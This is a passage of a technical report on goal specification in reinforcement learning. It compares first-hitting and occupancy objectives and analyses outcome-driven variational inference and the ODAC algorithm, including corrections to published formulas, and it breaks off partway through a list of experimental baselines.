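The paper concludes that the ANY query gives a smaller minimum distance to the target than the ALL query, while average distances are about the same. This is expected because the ALL query penalizes every step away from the target. But in the HalfCheetah results, the minimum distance under the ALL query exceeds the average, which is impossible if both cover the same steps. The Lobber numbers are consistent, but the gap of 0.11 is smaller than the reported spreads of about 0.2.

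The second experiment tested learned events on three tasks. A point mass had to cross a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 meters away, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The agent had 1,000 examples of success for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm. The table gives the final distance to the goal, again averaged over five trials. In the last column, the agent instead received a reward of 1 whenever it was truly in the goal region.

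| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True event as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the fixed classifier on every task, and on the two harder tasks it did better than using the true event. The choice of query made almost no difference to VICE, but the experiment was not well suited to detecting a difference. Final distance measures where the agent is at one fixed step, so an agent that reached the goal and then left would score badly despite satisfying the ANY query. These results are good evidence for learning events from examples, but they provide little evidence about which event to choose.

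### Arriving once or being there at the end

The ANY query has a counterpart with a random clock: the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal at least once before the clock stops. Let τ be the move on which it first lands on the goal, with τ ≥ 1. The clock must keep running through the first τ−1 moves, so the first-hitting probability is

H(s) = E[γ^(τ−1)]

where a run that never reaches the goal contributes zero. Its recursion is

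H(s, a) = p(g | s, a) + γ E[1{s′ ≠ g} H(s′, a′)]

This is the ANY recursion with an added factor of γ, the chance that the clock keeps running for another move.

First hitting and occupancy have a simple relationship. (The derivations here are the author's own, but Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, had already proved an equivalent identity with time counted from 0.) Write M(s) for the occupancy of the goal from state s. To be at the goal when the clock stops, the agent must first get there in time, which has probability H(s). Once it lands on the goal, the clock stops immediately with probability 1−γ, and the agent succeeds. Otherwise it continues from g and succeeds with probability M(g). So

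M(s) = H(s) C, where C = (1−γ) + γ M(g)

H measures how well the agent gets to the goal, and C measures how well it stays there or returns. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the policy that always goes right has M(g) = 0.737, so C = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.737 = 0.763. The first-hitting probability H from cell 0 is 0.874. Multiplying H by C gives 0.667, the occupancy found earlier.

| Policy | H from cell 0 | C | Occupancy from cell 0 |
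|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.874 | 0.763 | 0.667 |
| Right in cells 0 and 1, left in cell 2 | 0.874 | 0.468 | 0.409 |
| Left or right at random | 0.724 | 0.419 | 0.303 |
| Always left | 0.526 | 0.190 | 0.100 |

The first two policies differ only in what they do at the goal. This difference doesn't affect the chance of reaching the goal from cell 0, but it changes the occupancy considerably.

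Even so, one policy maximizes both quantities. Setting s = g in the identity and solving for C gives

C = (1−γ) / (1 − γH(g))

where H(g) is the probability of returning to the goal before the clock stops. In a finite world, one policy maximizes H from every state at once, including from the goal, because this is an ordinary discounted problem that ends on arrival. That policy also maximizes C, since C increases with H(g), and therefore it maximizes the product. The reverse is true as well: a policy that maximizes occupancy from every state also maximizes H from every state.

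This guarantee covers only the best policy. Counting every visit to the goal can still rank two imperfect policies differently from counting only the first arrival. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) shows this with a grid world in which one policy reaches the goal slowly but then returns to it forever, while another arrives quickly and never returns. The first has the higher discounted number of visits, and the second has the higher discount at first arrival. The paper also tests a version of MountainCar, in which a car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. The agent had to choose, from policies with different engine power, the one that would reach a given location soonest. Counting visits favoured low-power policies because the car slowed near the target and spent more time there. Choosing by first arrival gave nearly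 optimal results.

First hitting also helps with planning if we discount every move, including the first, and so use E[γ^τ] = γH instead of H. An agent can reach g through a waypoint w, so the best value of γH for the whole trip is at least the product of the best values for the two legs. Moskovitz and colleagues use such products to plan through a series of subgoals. Myers and colleagues take minus the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality even when transitions are random. They first divide occupancy by its value at the goal, which removes the factor C. Otherwise, the distance from a state to itself would generally not be zero.

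If the goal is absorbing, the agent can't leave, so M(g) = 1, C = 1, and occupancy equals the first-hitting probability. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (Baioumy, Lacerda and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the agent incurs a cost until it reaches such a goal. It uses a mixture of finite problems like Toussaint and Storkey's, but with a flat prior over lengths instead of a geometric one. A programmer who ends each episode on arrival, perhaps only to save computation, also makes the goal absorbing and removes any incentive for the agent to learn to stay there.

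The two events can be confused even in a formal derivation. Rudner and colleagues describe their stopping variable as first arrival, where the agent reaches the goal at time t given that it has not reached it before. But their probabilistic model draws the time independently of the states and does not exclude earlier visits, so with a geometric prior, the event in the model is being at the goal when the clock stops. For the random policy in cell 0, the log evidence for this event is log 0.303 = −1.19, whereas for first arrival it would be log 0.724 = −0.32.

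### When the goal is only part of the state

The identity M = HC relies on the agent always arriving in exactly the same state. If the goal fixes only some features, such as position, the agent can arrive at high speed or at rest, and its chance of staying at the goal depends on that speed.

Suppose a robot has two routes to a goal position. On the first, it gets there on move 1 but is going so fast that it overshoots and never returns. On the second, it arrives on move 3 and stays. With γ = 0.9:

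| Route | First-hitting probability | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives on move 1 and overshoots | 1 | 0.1 |
| Arrives on move 3 and stays | 0.81 | 0.81 |

First hitting favours the fast route, and occupancy favours the slow one. (Occupancy does so for any γ above about 0.62.) The general relationship is now

M(s) = E[γ^(τ−1) C(s_τ)], where C(x) = (1−γ) + γ M(x)

so C depends on the full state in which the agent arrives. It no longer factors out, and maximizing H can mean choosing arrivals with a low C.

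A tolerance around the goal has the same effect, because the target region can contain different states. If continuous noise spreads out every next state, return visits become rarer as the region shrinks around a complete state. C then approaches 1−γ for every arrival, and both quantities again rank policies the same way.

The designer could add zero velocity to the goal, so that overshooting no longer counts. Extending the goal to the complete state makes the two events agree again, but may require details nobody cares about, such as the angle of every joint. Rudner and colleagues used both kinds of goal. For their ant and one robot arm, the goal included the desired positions and joints, while for another arm it was only the position of an object.

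*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) has the user choose the features explicitly, by supplying a reference state and a mask that marks which coordinates matter. A goal for a cube can specify its position, to within 4 centimeters, or its orientation, to within about 20 degrees, and ignore everything else. A run succeeds if any state in it meets the condition, even if the agent later leaves. The paper describes this as the standard evaluation for such tasks. An algorithm that maximizes occupancy is therefore often graded on first hitting, and with partial goals the two criteria may favor different policies.

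*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both measures because they can diverge significantly when an agent overshoots or is unstable on arrival. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports both for its method on nine simulated tasks. In a maze, a humanoid robot reached the goal in 8.4% of episodes but spent an average of 3.6 of 1,000 steps near it. In an easier pushing task, the agent succeeded in 55.4% of episodes and spent an average of 297.8 steps near the goal. These averages include failed episodes, so they understate how long the agent stayed near the goal when it succeeded. If all the time near the goal came from successful episodes, the agent spent about 43 steps there per success in the maze and about 540 in the pushing task. Even when the humanoid reached the goal, then, it either left soon afterward or arrived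 very late.

### Conditions along the way and uncertain goals

Sometimes the agent must reach the goal without doing damage first. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) ask in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* whether the agent can enter a target region without first entering a failure region. We can't answer this by treating reaching the target and avoiding failure as separate problems, because from some states the agent can do either but not both.

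Their method gives each state two margins, one that is positive outside the target and one that is positive inside the failure region. At each time step, the method takes the larger of the current target margin and the largest failure margin so far. A trajectory's score is the minimum of these values over time, and it is zero or below exactly when the trajectory succeeds. The method also uses γ as the probability that the episode continues. For any γ below 1, it misses some states from which success is possible but never includes one from which success is impossible, and the approximation improves as γ approaches 1. These guarantees assume known margins and deterministic dynamics. The margins specify the event precisely, but the designer has to write them, usually as distances, which brings back some of the manual work that goal specification was supposed to avoid.

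The designer or the robot may also be unsure where the goal is. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, by Conkey and Hermans, represents the goal as a probability distribution over states. A single point becomes a Dirac distribution, a region of equally good states becomes a uniform distribution, and a noisy estimate of a moving target becomes a Gaussian. The planner predicts the distribution of the robot's final state and minimizes its difference from the goal distribution, plus any penalties along the way.

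The choice of plan can depend on how we measure the difference between the robot's final states and the goal distribution. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be cell A or cell B, and the robot can either go to A for certain or go to each with probability one half. Both plans have a 50% chance of ending at the true goal. Cross-entropy, which averages −log p(goal) over the robot's final states, is log 2 for both. The KL divergence from the robot's distribution to the goal distribution is log 2 for the first plan and zero for the second, so minimizing it selects the second. That makes sense if the designer wants a group of robots to spread out over both cells, but randomizing gains nothing if there is one robot and one unknown goal.

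## Inferring a policy when the arrival time is unknown

Once the designer has chosen a clock and a goal event, the agent must infer which actions make the event likely. Rudner and colleagues do this with outcome-driven variational inference, which approximates the posterior over actions when the number of moves needed is unknown. The result looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with the logarithm of a probability as its reward. The derivation starts with a known arrival time, where most of the formula appears, and follows the published equations with corrections to a few signs and summation limits.

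### A known arrival time

Suppose the agent should be at the goal after exactly k moves. It starts in s₀, and action aₜ takes it from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The probability that the prior policy produces a particular trajectory and that this trajectory ends at the goal is a product of three parts:

- the prior probabilities p(aₜ | sₜ) of all k actions;
- the transition probabilities p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) of the first k−1 moves;
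- the one-step goal likelihood of the last move, p(g | s_(k−1), a_(k−1)).

Dividing this product by P(sₖ = g | s₀), the total probability of the goal event, gives the posterior over trajectories.

For example, let k = 2 in the three-cell corridor, with the agent in cell 0 and a uniform prior policy. The goal event has probability 0.2925, and its logarithm, the log evidence, is −1.23. The posterior probability that the first move was to the right is 0.71. The posterior also shows the optimism about luck described earlier. A move left from cell 0 leaves the agent there with probability 0.8, but among the successful trajectories only 47% of such moves do, and in the rest the agent slips toward the goal.

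Rudner and colleagues avoid this optimism by searching only among distributions q that combine some policy π with the true dynamics. Each q assigns a trajectory the probability

q = π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) ... p(s_(k−1) | s_(k−2), a_(k−2)) π(a_(k−1) | s_(k−1))

The last state is missing because it is fixed at g. π depends on the agent's current state, so the result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. The paper contrasts this with Attias's early method, which plans the whole list in advance.

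The next step is to write out the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities for the first k−1 moves, so these cancel. What remains is

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(sₖ = g | s₀) − F

where

F = E[log p(g | s_(k−1), a_(k−1))] − Σ E[KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ))], summed over t = 0, ..., k−1

The expectations are over trajectories that π produces under the true dynamics. F is the variational bound for this problem. Maximizing it favors policies whose last move is likely to land on the goal, with a penalty at every move equal to the KL divergence of π from the prior policy.

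This is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is zero until the last move and log p(g | s, a) on that move. In the two-move example, the best policy goes right first with probability 0.74, slightly more than the exact posterior's 0.71, because it gives less weight to left moves that needed luck to reach the goal. Its bound is −1.34, below the log evidence of −1.23.

The sum must include the last action. The published formula stops one action earlier, and the error is easiest to see when k = 1. The formula then has no action term, so always going right from cell 1 scores log 0.8 = −0.22. This is above the log evidence of −0.80, so the formula no longer gives a lower bound. Subtracting the missing log 2 gives −0.92, as in the single-move example at the start of the report.

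A practical drawback of a known arrival time is that the best action depends on how many moves are left. In cell 0, both actions have the same 10% chance of reaching the goal with one move left, but going right is much better with two moves left. The agent therefore needs a separate value function for each number of remaining moves.

### An unknown arrival time

Now let the stopping time K be another hidden variable. Its prior is the geometric clock, P(K = k) = (1−γ)γ^(k−1). The approximation q gets its own distribution over stopping times, which one can describe by a stop probability for each move. Let uₖ be the probability under q that the clock stops after move k if it has not stopped before. The chance that the clock is still running when the agent makes move k is then

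Rₖ = (1−u₁)(1−u₂) ... (1−u_(k−1))

and the chance that it stops right after that move is Rₖuₖ. This distribution does not depend on where the agent goes in a particular run, so one can imagine the trajectory continuing forever and draw the stopping time separately.

The same cancellation as before leaves the average log-likelihood of the last move, minus the action costs up to the stopping time, minus the KL divergence between the two distributions over stopping times. To turn this into a recursion, one has to work out how much each move contributes:

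- The goal likelihood of move k counts only if the clock stops after it, so its weight is Rₖuₖ.
- The action cost of move k counts whenever the agent makes that move, so its weight is Rₖ. A trajectory that stops later also contains this action.
- The KL divergence between the stopping-time distributions splits into one comparison per move. This comparison matters only if the clock is still running, so its weight is also Rₖ.

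The contribution of each move, apart from its action cost, is therefore Rₖ times the reward

r(s, a) = u log p(g | s, a) − KL(u ‖ 1−γ)

where the divergence compares two stop probabilities:

KL(u ‖ 1−γ) = u log(u / (1−γ)) + (1−u) log((1−u) / γ)

Factoring out the survival probability 1−u from all later moves gives a pair of equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1−u) E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] − KL(π(· | s) ‖ p(· | s))

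where s′ comes from the dynamics and a from the policy. V(s₀) is the complete variational bound. The action cost carries a minus sign, as in the paper's main theorem. The paper's later definition of the update has a plus sign, which would pay the agent for departing from the prior policy.

The designer can let u vary to tighten the bound, as ODAC does, or fix it at the prior value 1−γ. In the second case the divergence is zero and the recursion becomes

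Q(s, a) = (1−γ) log p(g | s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

This is the recursion for occupancy with log p(g | s, a) in place of p(g | s, a), plus an action cost inside V. The rest of this section uses this fixed-discount version unless otherwise noted.

For a given Q, the policy that maximizes V in a state has a simple form:

π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

One can then alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it in this way. Rudner and colleagues prove that, in a finite world, this converges to the policy with the best variational bound, which is not necessarily the policy most likely to be at the goal.

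Because the geometric distribution over arrival times is memoryless, the agent no longer has to count remaining moves. It can also learn from stored transitions. The paper presents this as an advantage over VICE, which needs trajectories from the current policy.

### Which probability the bound limits

The log evidence is now the log-probability that the *prior policy* is at the goal when the clock stops. Summing over stopping times gives

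log P(goal event | s₀) = log Σ (1−γ)γ^(k−1) P(sₖ = g | s₀) = log M_prior(g | s₀)

where M_prior is the occupancy under the prior policy. From cell 0 of the corridor, with a uniform prior, this is log 0.303 = −1.19. Training changes π but not this constant, so a higher bound means only that q is closer to the posterior. The paper describes its objective as a lower bound on the log-marginal likelihood of achieving the outcome. This is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean the learned agent's chance of success.

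A bound on the learned agent's chance of success does exist, and it follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Let W be the average log-likelihood of the last move when the agent follows π and the clock is geometric. Then

W = E[log p(g | s_(K−1), a_(K−1))] ≤ log E[p(g | s_(K−1), a_(K−1))] = log Mπ(g | s₀)

The last step holds because the average one-step goal likelihood at the stopping time is the occupancy. The variational bound equals W minus the action costs, which cannot be negative, so it is also at most log Mπ. The bound therefore cannot exceed the log occupancy of either the prior policy or the learned policy.

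The table gives the values from cell 0, where the log evidence is −1.19 in every row.

| Policy | W | Total action cost | Variational bound | Log occupancy of this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right at random | −1.699 | 0 | −1.699 | −1.193 |
| Best policy under the bound | −1.582 | 0.059 | −1.641 | −1.071 |
| Always right | −0.618 | 6.931 | −7.550 | −0.405 |

Without action costs, the policy of always going right scores −0.618. This is below the policy's log occupancy of −0.405, as Jensen's inequality requires, but above the log evidence. So without these costs the objective is not a lower bound on the log evidence, though it is still a lower bound on the learned policy's log occupancy.

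Even the best policy stays 0.45 below the log evidence. About 0.05 of this gap comes from fixing the distribution over stopping times, because an exact posterior would put less weight on stopping after the first move, when the agent has only a 10% chance of being at the goal. The remaining 0.40 comes from keeping the true dynamics and using the same policy for every stopping time.

### The weight of the action cost

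Always going right is the best way to reach the goal, but it has by far the lowest bound in the table. The reason is that the likelihood and the action cost have very different total weights. Over the whole run, the weights on the goal likelihood add up to

(1−γ)(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 1

because the clock stops exactly once. The weights on the action cost add up to 1/(1−γ), the average number of moves. With γ = 0.9, the agent pays for ten actions on average and receives one log-likelihood. Each deterministic choice costs log 2 = 0.69, so always going right costs 6.93, more than any improvement in the likelihood can repay.

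The best policy under the bound therefore stays close to random. It goes right with probability 52.0% in cell 0, 57.7% in cell 1 and 55.7% in cell 2. Exactly conditioning on success once gives almost the same probabilities (52.0%, 57.5% and 55.5%), so the preference for going right is weak mostly because of conditioning only once, and the variational approximation has little effect. At γ = 0.99, when the agent makes 100 moves on average, the best policy goes right only 50.2% of the time in cell 0.

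A designer who wants a more decisive agent can multiply the action cost by a weight w below 1. For γ = 0.9, the best policies are then as follows.

| Weight w | Right in cell 0 | Right in cell 1 | Right in cell 2 | Occupancy from cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 0.343 |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 96.5% | 89.4% | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.667 |

Lowering the weight w on the action cost changes the goal event. Dividing the weighted objective by w restores a unit action cost but replaces log p with log p^(1/w). With w = 0.1, the likelihood becomes p¹⁰, the probability that ten independent repetitions of the last move would all land on the goal. The agent becomes more decisive because meeting this stricter condition would be much stronger evidence about its actions. The weighted objective can also exceed the original log evidence, but not the log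 occupancy of the learned policy.

Another way to weaken the prior is to repeat the inference, using each round's policy as the prior for the next. The old policy has no action cost relative to itself, so its bound in the new round equals its W. The new policy's bound is at least as high, and its W is at least as high as that bound because W leaves out the action cost. W therefore never falls from one round to the next. The EM algorithm of Toussaint and Storkey repeats its conditioning in the same way, but it raises the occupancy itself rather than an average of logarithms.

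### How the experiments set the weight

Rudner and colleagues give the action cost a weight of 1 in their theory but use a different weight in their experiments. In a demonstration on an 8 × 8 grid, they set the weight to 0.01 and the survival probability to 0.5, so the ratio of the total weight on the action cost to the total weight on the likelihood is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. With a weight of 1 and the survival probability of 0.99 that they use elsewhere, the ratio would be 100, which is 5,000 times as large.

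The robot experiments rescale both terms during training. All of them use a uniform prior policy, so the action cost is a constant minus the policy's entropy, and penalizing the cost is equivalent to rewarding randomness. With a fixed γ, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's score, and the algorithm can leave it out. The appendix describes two adjustments:

- The algorithm divides every reward by a running average of the largest reward magnitude in each batch.
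- It multiplies the entropy by a weight that it keeps adjusting so that the policy's entropy stays above a target. The target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −8 for the four-legged ant.

For continuous actions, entropy can be negative. A target of −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37. The designer's choice of target therefore largely determines how random the policy is, regardless of the randomness the goal likelihoods would imply.

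Some rescaling is hard to avoid because the likelihoods in these tasks are densities from a learned model and can vary enormously. For the ant and several robot-arm tasks, the model uses a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with exponential tails) with a fixed standard deviation of 0.00001, according to the appendix. Missing the goal by 0.01 in one coordinate then lowers the log-likelihood by at least 1,000. Even after multiplication by a stop probability of 0.01, the difference is 10 or more per move, so at a weight of 1 the likelihood could easily dominate the action cost. The corridor has the opposite problem because its likelihoods differ only by a factor of eight. A weight of 1 can therefore produce an almost random agent or an almost deterministic one, depending on how sharply the model distinguishes near misses from distant ones.

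The appendix also leaves some doubt about the reward, because its pseudocode uses log p(g | s, a), while the main text multiplies this by the stop probability. The two versions generally differ in ODAC, where the stop probability varies. If it were constant, dividing by the largest reward would eventually cancel it and the versions would agree.

During evaluation, the robots use the mean of the learned policy instead of sampling from it, which also makes the action cost less visible in the results. If the agent in the corridor similarly took the more likely action in each cell, the nearly random policy from the first row of the table would always go right, and its occupancy from cell 0 would rise from 0.343 to 0.667. Good evaluation results therefore do not show that sampling from the inferred posterior would also work well.

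Together, these choices mean that the experiments test a log-likelihood reward with a tuned entropy bonus and provide little information about the policy that maximizes the bound on the log evidence.

### Logarithms and risk

The action cost is easy to reweight, but even without it, averaging logarithms can favour the wrong action, as in the gamble at the start of the report. To compare this averaging with exact conditioning, suppose the agent makes two moves and chooses only the first. A safe action leads to a state where the last move reaches the goal with probability 0.3. A gamble leads with equal probability to a state where that probability is 0.8 or to one where it is 0.01. The gamble is the better action because its overall probability of success is 0.405.

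| Method | Score of safe action | Score of gamble | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning (log of the average) | −1.20 | −0.90 | 57% |
| True dynamics kept fixed (average of the logs) | −1.20 | −2.41 | 23% |

The last column assumes a uniform prior and an action cost with weight 1. Repeating the inference with updated priors would strengthen each preference until the agent always gambled under exact conditioning and always played safe under the variational method.

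Exact conditioning ranks the actions correctly but overstates the chance of reaching the good state. Given success, the probability that the gamble led to the good state is 0.400 / 0.405, or about 99%, although the gamble actually leads there 50% of the time. Someone who used the posterior trajectories as a forecast would hardly prepare for the bad state. Keeping the true dynamics corrects the forecast, but it also moves the logarithm inside the average over next states, which reverses the ranking.

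This is a form of risk aversion. The average of the logs is the log of the geometric mean, and the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.01 is 0.089. The agent therefore values the gamble no more than a known 8.9% chance of success. It is averse to variation in the chance of success rather than to failure, since the safe action fails 70% of the time and the gamble only 59.5%.

The aversion also depends heavily on the chance of success from the bad state. Lowering that chance from one in a hundred to one in a million would barely change the gamble's overall chance of success, from 0.405 to 0.400, but would lower its score from −2.41 to −7.02. A learned model has to estimate such tiny likelihoods, usually for states far from the goal where it has seen no successful transitions, so errors that hardly affect the estimated chance of success can change which action the agent prefers.

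This risk aversion arises only because the approximation needs a logarithm, although someone could defend it as caution. A designer who wants caution could add it explicitly, for example by making dangerous states part of the goal event.

The corridor does not show this problem, for a simple reason. Its one-step goal likelihood is always either 0.1 or 0.8. When a likelihood has only two possible values, its logarithm is a linear function of it, so the average log-likelihood is a linear function of occupancy:

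W = log 0.1 + (log 8 / 0.7)(M − 0.1) ≈ −2.30 + 2.97(M − 0.1)

For example, M = 0.667 gives W = −0.618, the value for always going right. W and occupancy therefore rank all policies in the corridor in the same order. They can disagree only if there are at least three different likelihoods, as in the gamble. So a test environment with just "near" and "far" states could make the two objectives look equivalent when in general they are not.

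The logarithm is also inside the average over stopping times. In a corridor with no randomness where the goal is three moves away, an agent that always goes right arrives on move 3 and stays, so with γ = 0.9 its occupancy is 0.81. But the clock stops after the first move with probability 0.1, and the agent has no chance of being at the goal by then. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity. This happens for every policy, so the fixed-discount bound is the same for a perfect agent as for one that never moves. Fu and colleagues' discounted ANY query fails for the same reason. The method therefore needs either a likelihood model that is positive everywhere or a stop probability that can fall to zero while the goal is out of reach.

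An algorithm can avoid both problems by learning the occupancy first and taking its logarithm afterwards. The occupancy recursion averages probabilities, and taking the logarithm at the end does not change which action is best. But far from the goal, the probabilities can be so small that a learner cannot distinguish them from zero, even though their logarithms still differ by usable amounts.

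## Learning the discount from the goal

With a fixed discount factor, the probability of stopping is the same in every state, even where the agent cannot reach the goal with its next move. The variational bound also allows the stop probability u to vary by state. Rudner and colleagues derive the u that maximizes the bound, and their algorithm, the Outcome-Driven Actor-Critic (ODAC), recomputes it throughout training, so the agent learns its discount factor from the goal.

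### The optimal stop probability

The part of the bound that depends on u weighs the current move against the future, with a penalty for departing from the prior:

u log p(g | s, a) + (1−u) E[V(s′)] − KL(u ‖ 1−γ)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the log-odds of survival:

log((1−u) / u) = E[V(s′)] − log p(g | s, a) + log(γ / (1−γ))

The paper writes this with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds into a probability:

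1−u = σ(E[Q(s′, a′)] − log p(g | s, a) + log(γ / (1−γ)))

The published formula uses the expected next Q where the derivative gives V, because the proof drops the KL divergence between the policy and the prior policy at the next step. With two actions, a uniform prior policy and a deterministic next action, this missing term is log 2, so the published formula gives odds of survival twice as high as the correct formula does.

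If the expected next value equals log p(g | s, a), the survival probability stays at its prior value, γ. For γ = 0.99 the prior log-odds are 4.6, so the survival probability falls to one half when the expected next value is 4.6 below log p(g | s, a), which corresponds to a likelihood 99 times smaller. Changing the units of a probability density adds the same constant to both terms, so it doesn't affect the survival probability.

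Take the corridor with γ = 0.9 and an agent that always goes right, and leave out action costs. The fixed-discount values are −0.618 in cell 0 and −0.410 in cells 1 and 2. After a move right from either cell 0 or cell 1, the expected next value is

0.1 × (−0.618) + 0.9 × (−0.410) = −0.431

In cell 0, log p(g | s, a) is −2.303, so the log-odds of survival are −0.431 + 2.303 + 2.197 = 4.069 and survival rises from 0.9 to 0.983. In cell 1, log p(g | s, a) is −0.223, so the log-odds are 1.989 and survival falls from 0.9 to 0.880. The process is therefore more likely to continue where the next move will probably miss the goal, and slightly more likely to stop where it will probably reach it.

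| Clock | Survival in cell 0 | Survival in cells 1 and 2 | Value from cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the prior | 0.900 | 0.900 | −0.618 |
| After one update | 0.983 | 0.880 | −0.415 |
| After repeated updates | 0.985 | 0.891 | −0.409 |
| Best clock with survival of at most 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.881 | −0.604 |

The log occupancy of this policy from cell 0 is −0.405, so the learned clock removes almost all of the gap. (The last row becomes relevant below, because ODAC imposes such a limit.)

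Substituting the optimal u back into the bound shows why the gap is so small:

Q(s, a) = log((1−γ) p(g | s, a) + γ exp(E[V(s′)]))

This is the logarithm of the occupancy recursion, except that it averages the log-values of the next states instead of their probabilities. In a deterministic world, each action leads to only one next state, so Q is exactly the log occupancy, apart from action costs. For the agent whose goal is three moves away in a corridor without randomness, the bound was minus infinity with a fixed discount, and is log 0.81, or −0.21, with the optimal clock. The agent is still averse to gambles, because that aversion comes from the average over next states.

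The stopping time now depends on where the agent is, whereas the original objective drew it separately from the trajectory. The new objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence, but a much tighter one. With action costs at weight 1 and a uniform prior policy, the best bound from cell 0 rises from −1.64 to −1.20, close to the log evidence of −1.19. The policy hardly changes, because the posterior being approximated is itself nearly random. The agent still goes right about 52%, 58% and 56% of the time in the three cells.

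### The Bellman operator and its convergence

The outcome-driven Bellman operator takes any estimate of Q and returns an updated one:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1−u) E[V(s′)]

The reward r and value V are the same as in the earlier recursion. This operator multiplies the next value by a survival probability that can change with the state and action, whereas the ordinary Bellman operator uses the same γ everywhere. The weight on the goal likelihood is u, so it changes too.

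Rudner and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a finite set of actions and an ergodic environment, roughly one in which the agent keeps returning to every state. It has three parts:

- Applying the operator repeatedly for a fixed policy converges to the variational bound.
- Improving the policy for a fixed clock never lowers the bound, and neither does setting the clock to its optimal value for a fixed policy.
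- Alternating between evaluation and improvement converges to the policy and clock with the highest bound.

The first part requires the operator to shrink errors. If survival never exceeds some β below 1, each application multiplies the largest error by at most β, as *AdaGamma* shows for discounts that depend on the state. The theorem relies on a more general result from White's *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016), which covers discounts that depend on the whole transition. According to Rudner and colleagues, that result requires survival below 1 in only one state, provided the agent's chain of states is ergodic. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) uses a similar idea, called "eventually discounting". It requires the expected product of the discount factors over the next n steps to be small enough that n applications together shrink the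 error, even if a single application does not.

The proof also assumes finite rewards, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. Log p(g | s, a) is finite only if every move has some chance of landing on the goal. The three-cell corridor meets this condition, but a large maze does not, since most cells are more than one move from the goal.

The proof of the third part starts from the objective's concavity in the stopping-time distribution, then uses joint concavity in the policy and clock without proving it. The conclusion still holds in a finite world with positive likelihoods and a clock that depends on state and action, because substituting the optimal clock and policy gives a recursion for V that shrinks errors and so has only one solution.

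Learning the discount along with the policy gives a bound at least as high as learning the policy with a fixed discount, because the fixed discount is one of the permitted choices. This corollary does not guarantee that the policy is at least as likely to reach the goal.

### ODAC step by step

ODAC replaces the exact quantities with neural networks: a policy, a critic for Q, and a model of the dynamics that predicts one step ahead. It works as follows:

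1. The agent receives a goal g, runs its current policy for an episode, and stores each transition (s, a, s′) together with g. The store holds up to a million transitions.
2. After every step, the algorithm samples 256 stored transitions and draws a next action a′ from the current policy for each.
3. The dynamics model computes log p(g | s, a).
4. The sigmoid formula gives the survival probability, using the single pair (s′, a′) in place of the expectation. The algorithm lowers any result above 0.99, the prior value, to 0.99.
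5. The reward is u log p(g | s, a) − KL(u ‖ 1−γ).
6. The critic moves Q(s, a, g) toward this reward plus (1−u)(Q(s′, a′, g) − log π(a′ | s′, g)). The next Q is the smaller of the estimates from two slowly updated copies of the critic.
7. The policy changes so as to increase Q − log π.
8. The dynamics model trains on the same transitions to make the observed next states more likely.
9. After the episode, hindsight relabelling adds copies of its transitions in which a later state from the same episode replaces the goal.

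Step 4 limits the survival probability because a value of 1 can make training unstable. With this limit, the learned survival probability can fall below the prior's but can't rise above it, although the theory allows both. In the corridor, a limit of 0.9 leaves the survival probability in cell 0 unchanged and raises the value there only from −0.618 to −0.604. Without the limit, it would rise to −0.409. The limit also brings back values of minus infinity whenever the likelihood can be zero. ODAC avoids this only because its model gives every next state a positive density.

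Step 5 includes the factor u, as in the main text. The appendix's pseudocode omits it, which would seriously distort the clock. Suppose log p(g | s, a) is −1 for every state and action. The future is then as good as the present, so survival should stay at 0.99. With the pseudocode's reward, Q becomes a sum of log-likelihoods instead of an average, so the future looks much worse than the current move and survival settles at about 0.56 (ignoring action costs). The paper doesn't say whether the sigmoid formula uses log p before or after the reward rescaling described earlier. This choice also affects how far the clock moves.

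### The 2021 experiments

Rudner and colleagues tested ODAC on six simulated tasks. In one, a point had to move around a box in two dimensions. In another, a four-legged ant had to reach a spot 5 meters away and take up a given pose. The other four used robot arms to push an object across a table (two tasks), close a window, and turn a faucet. The agent always pursued the same goal during training, which the researchers deliberately placed far from the start. They ran each method with four random seeds.

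There were four baselines:

- hindsight experience replay (HER), with a reward for coming within a tolerance of the goal;
- universal value density estimation (UVD), which combines sparse rewards with a generative model of occupancy;
- DISCERN, which trains a classifier and uses its output as the reward;
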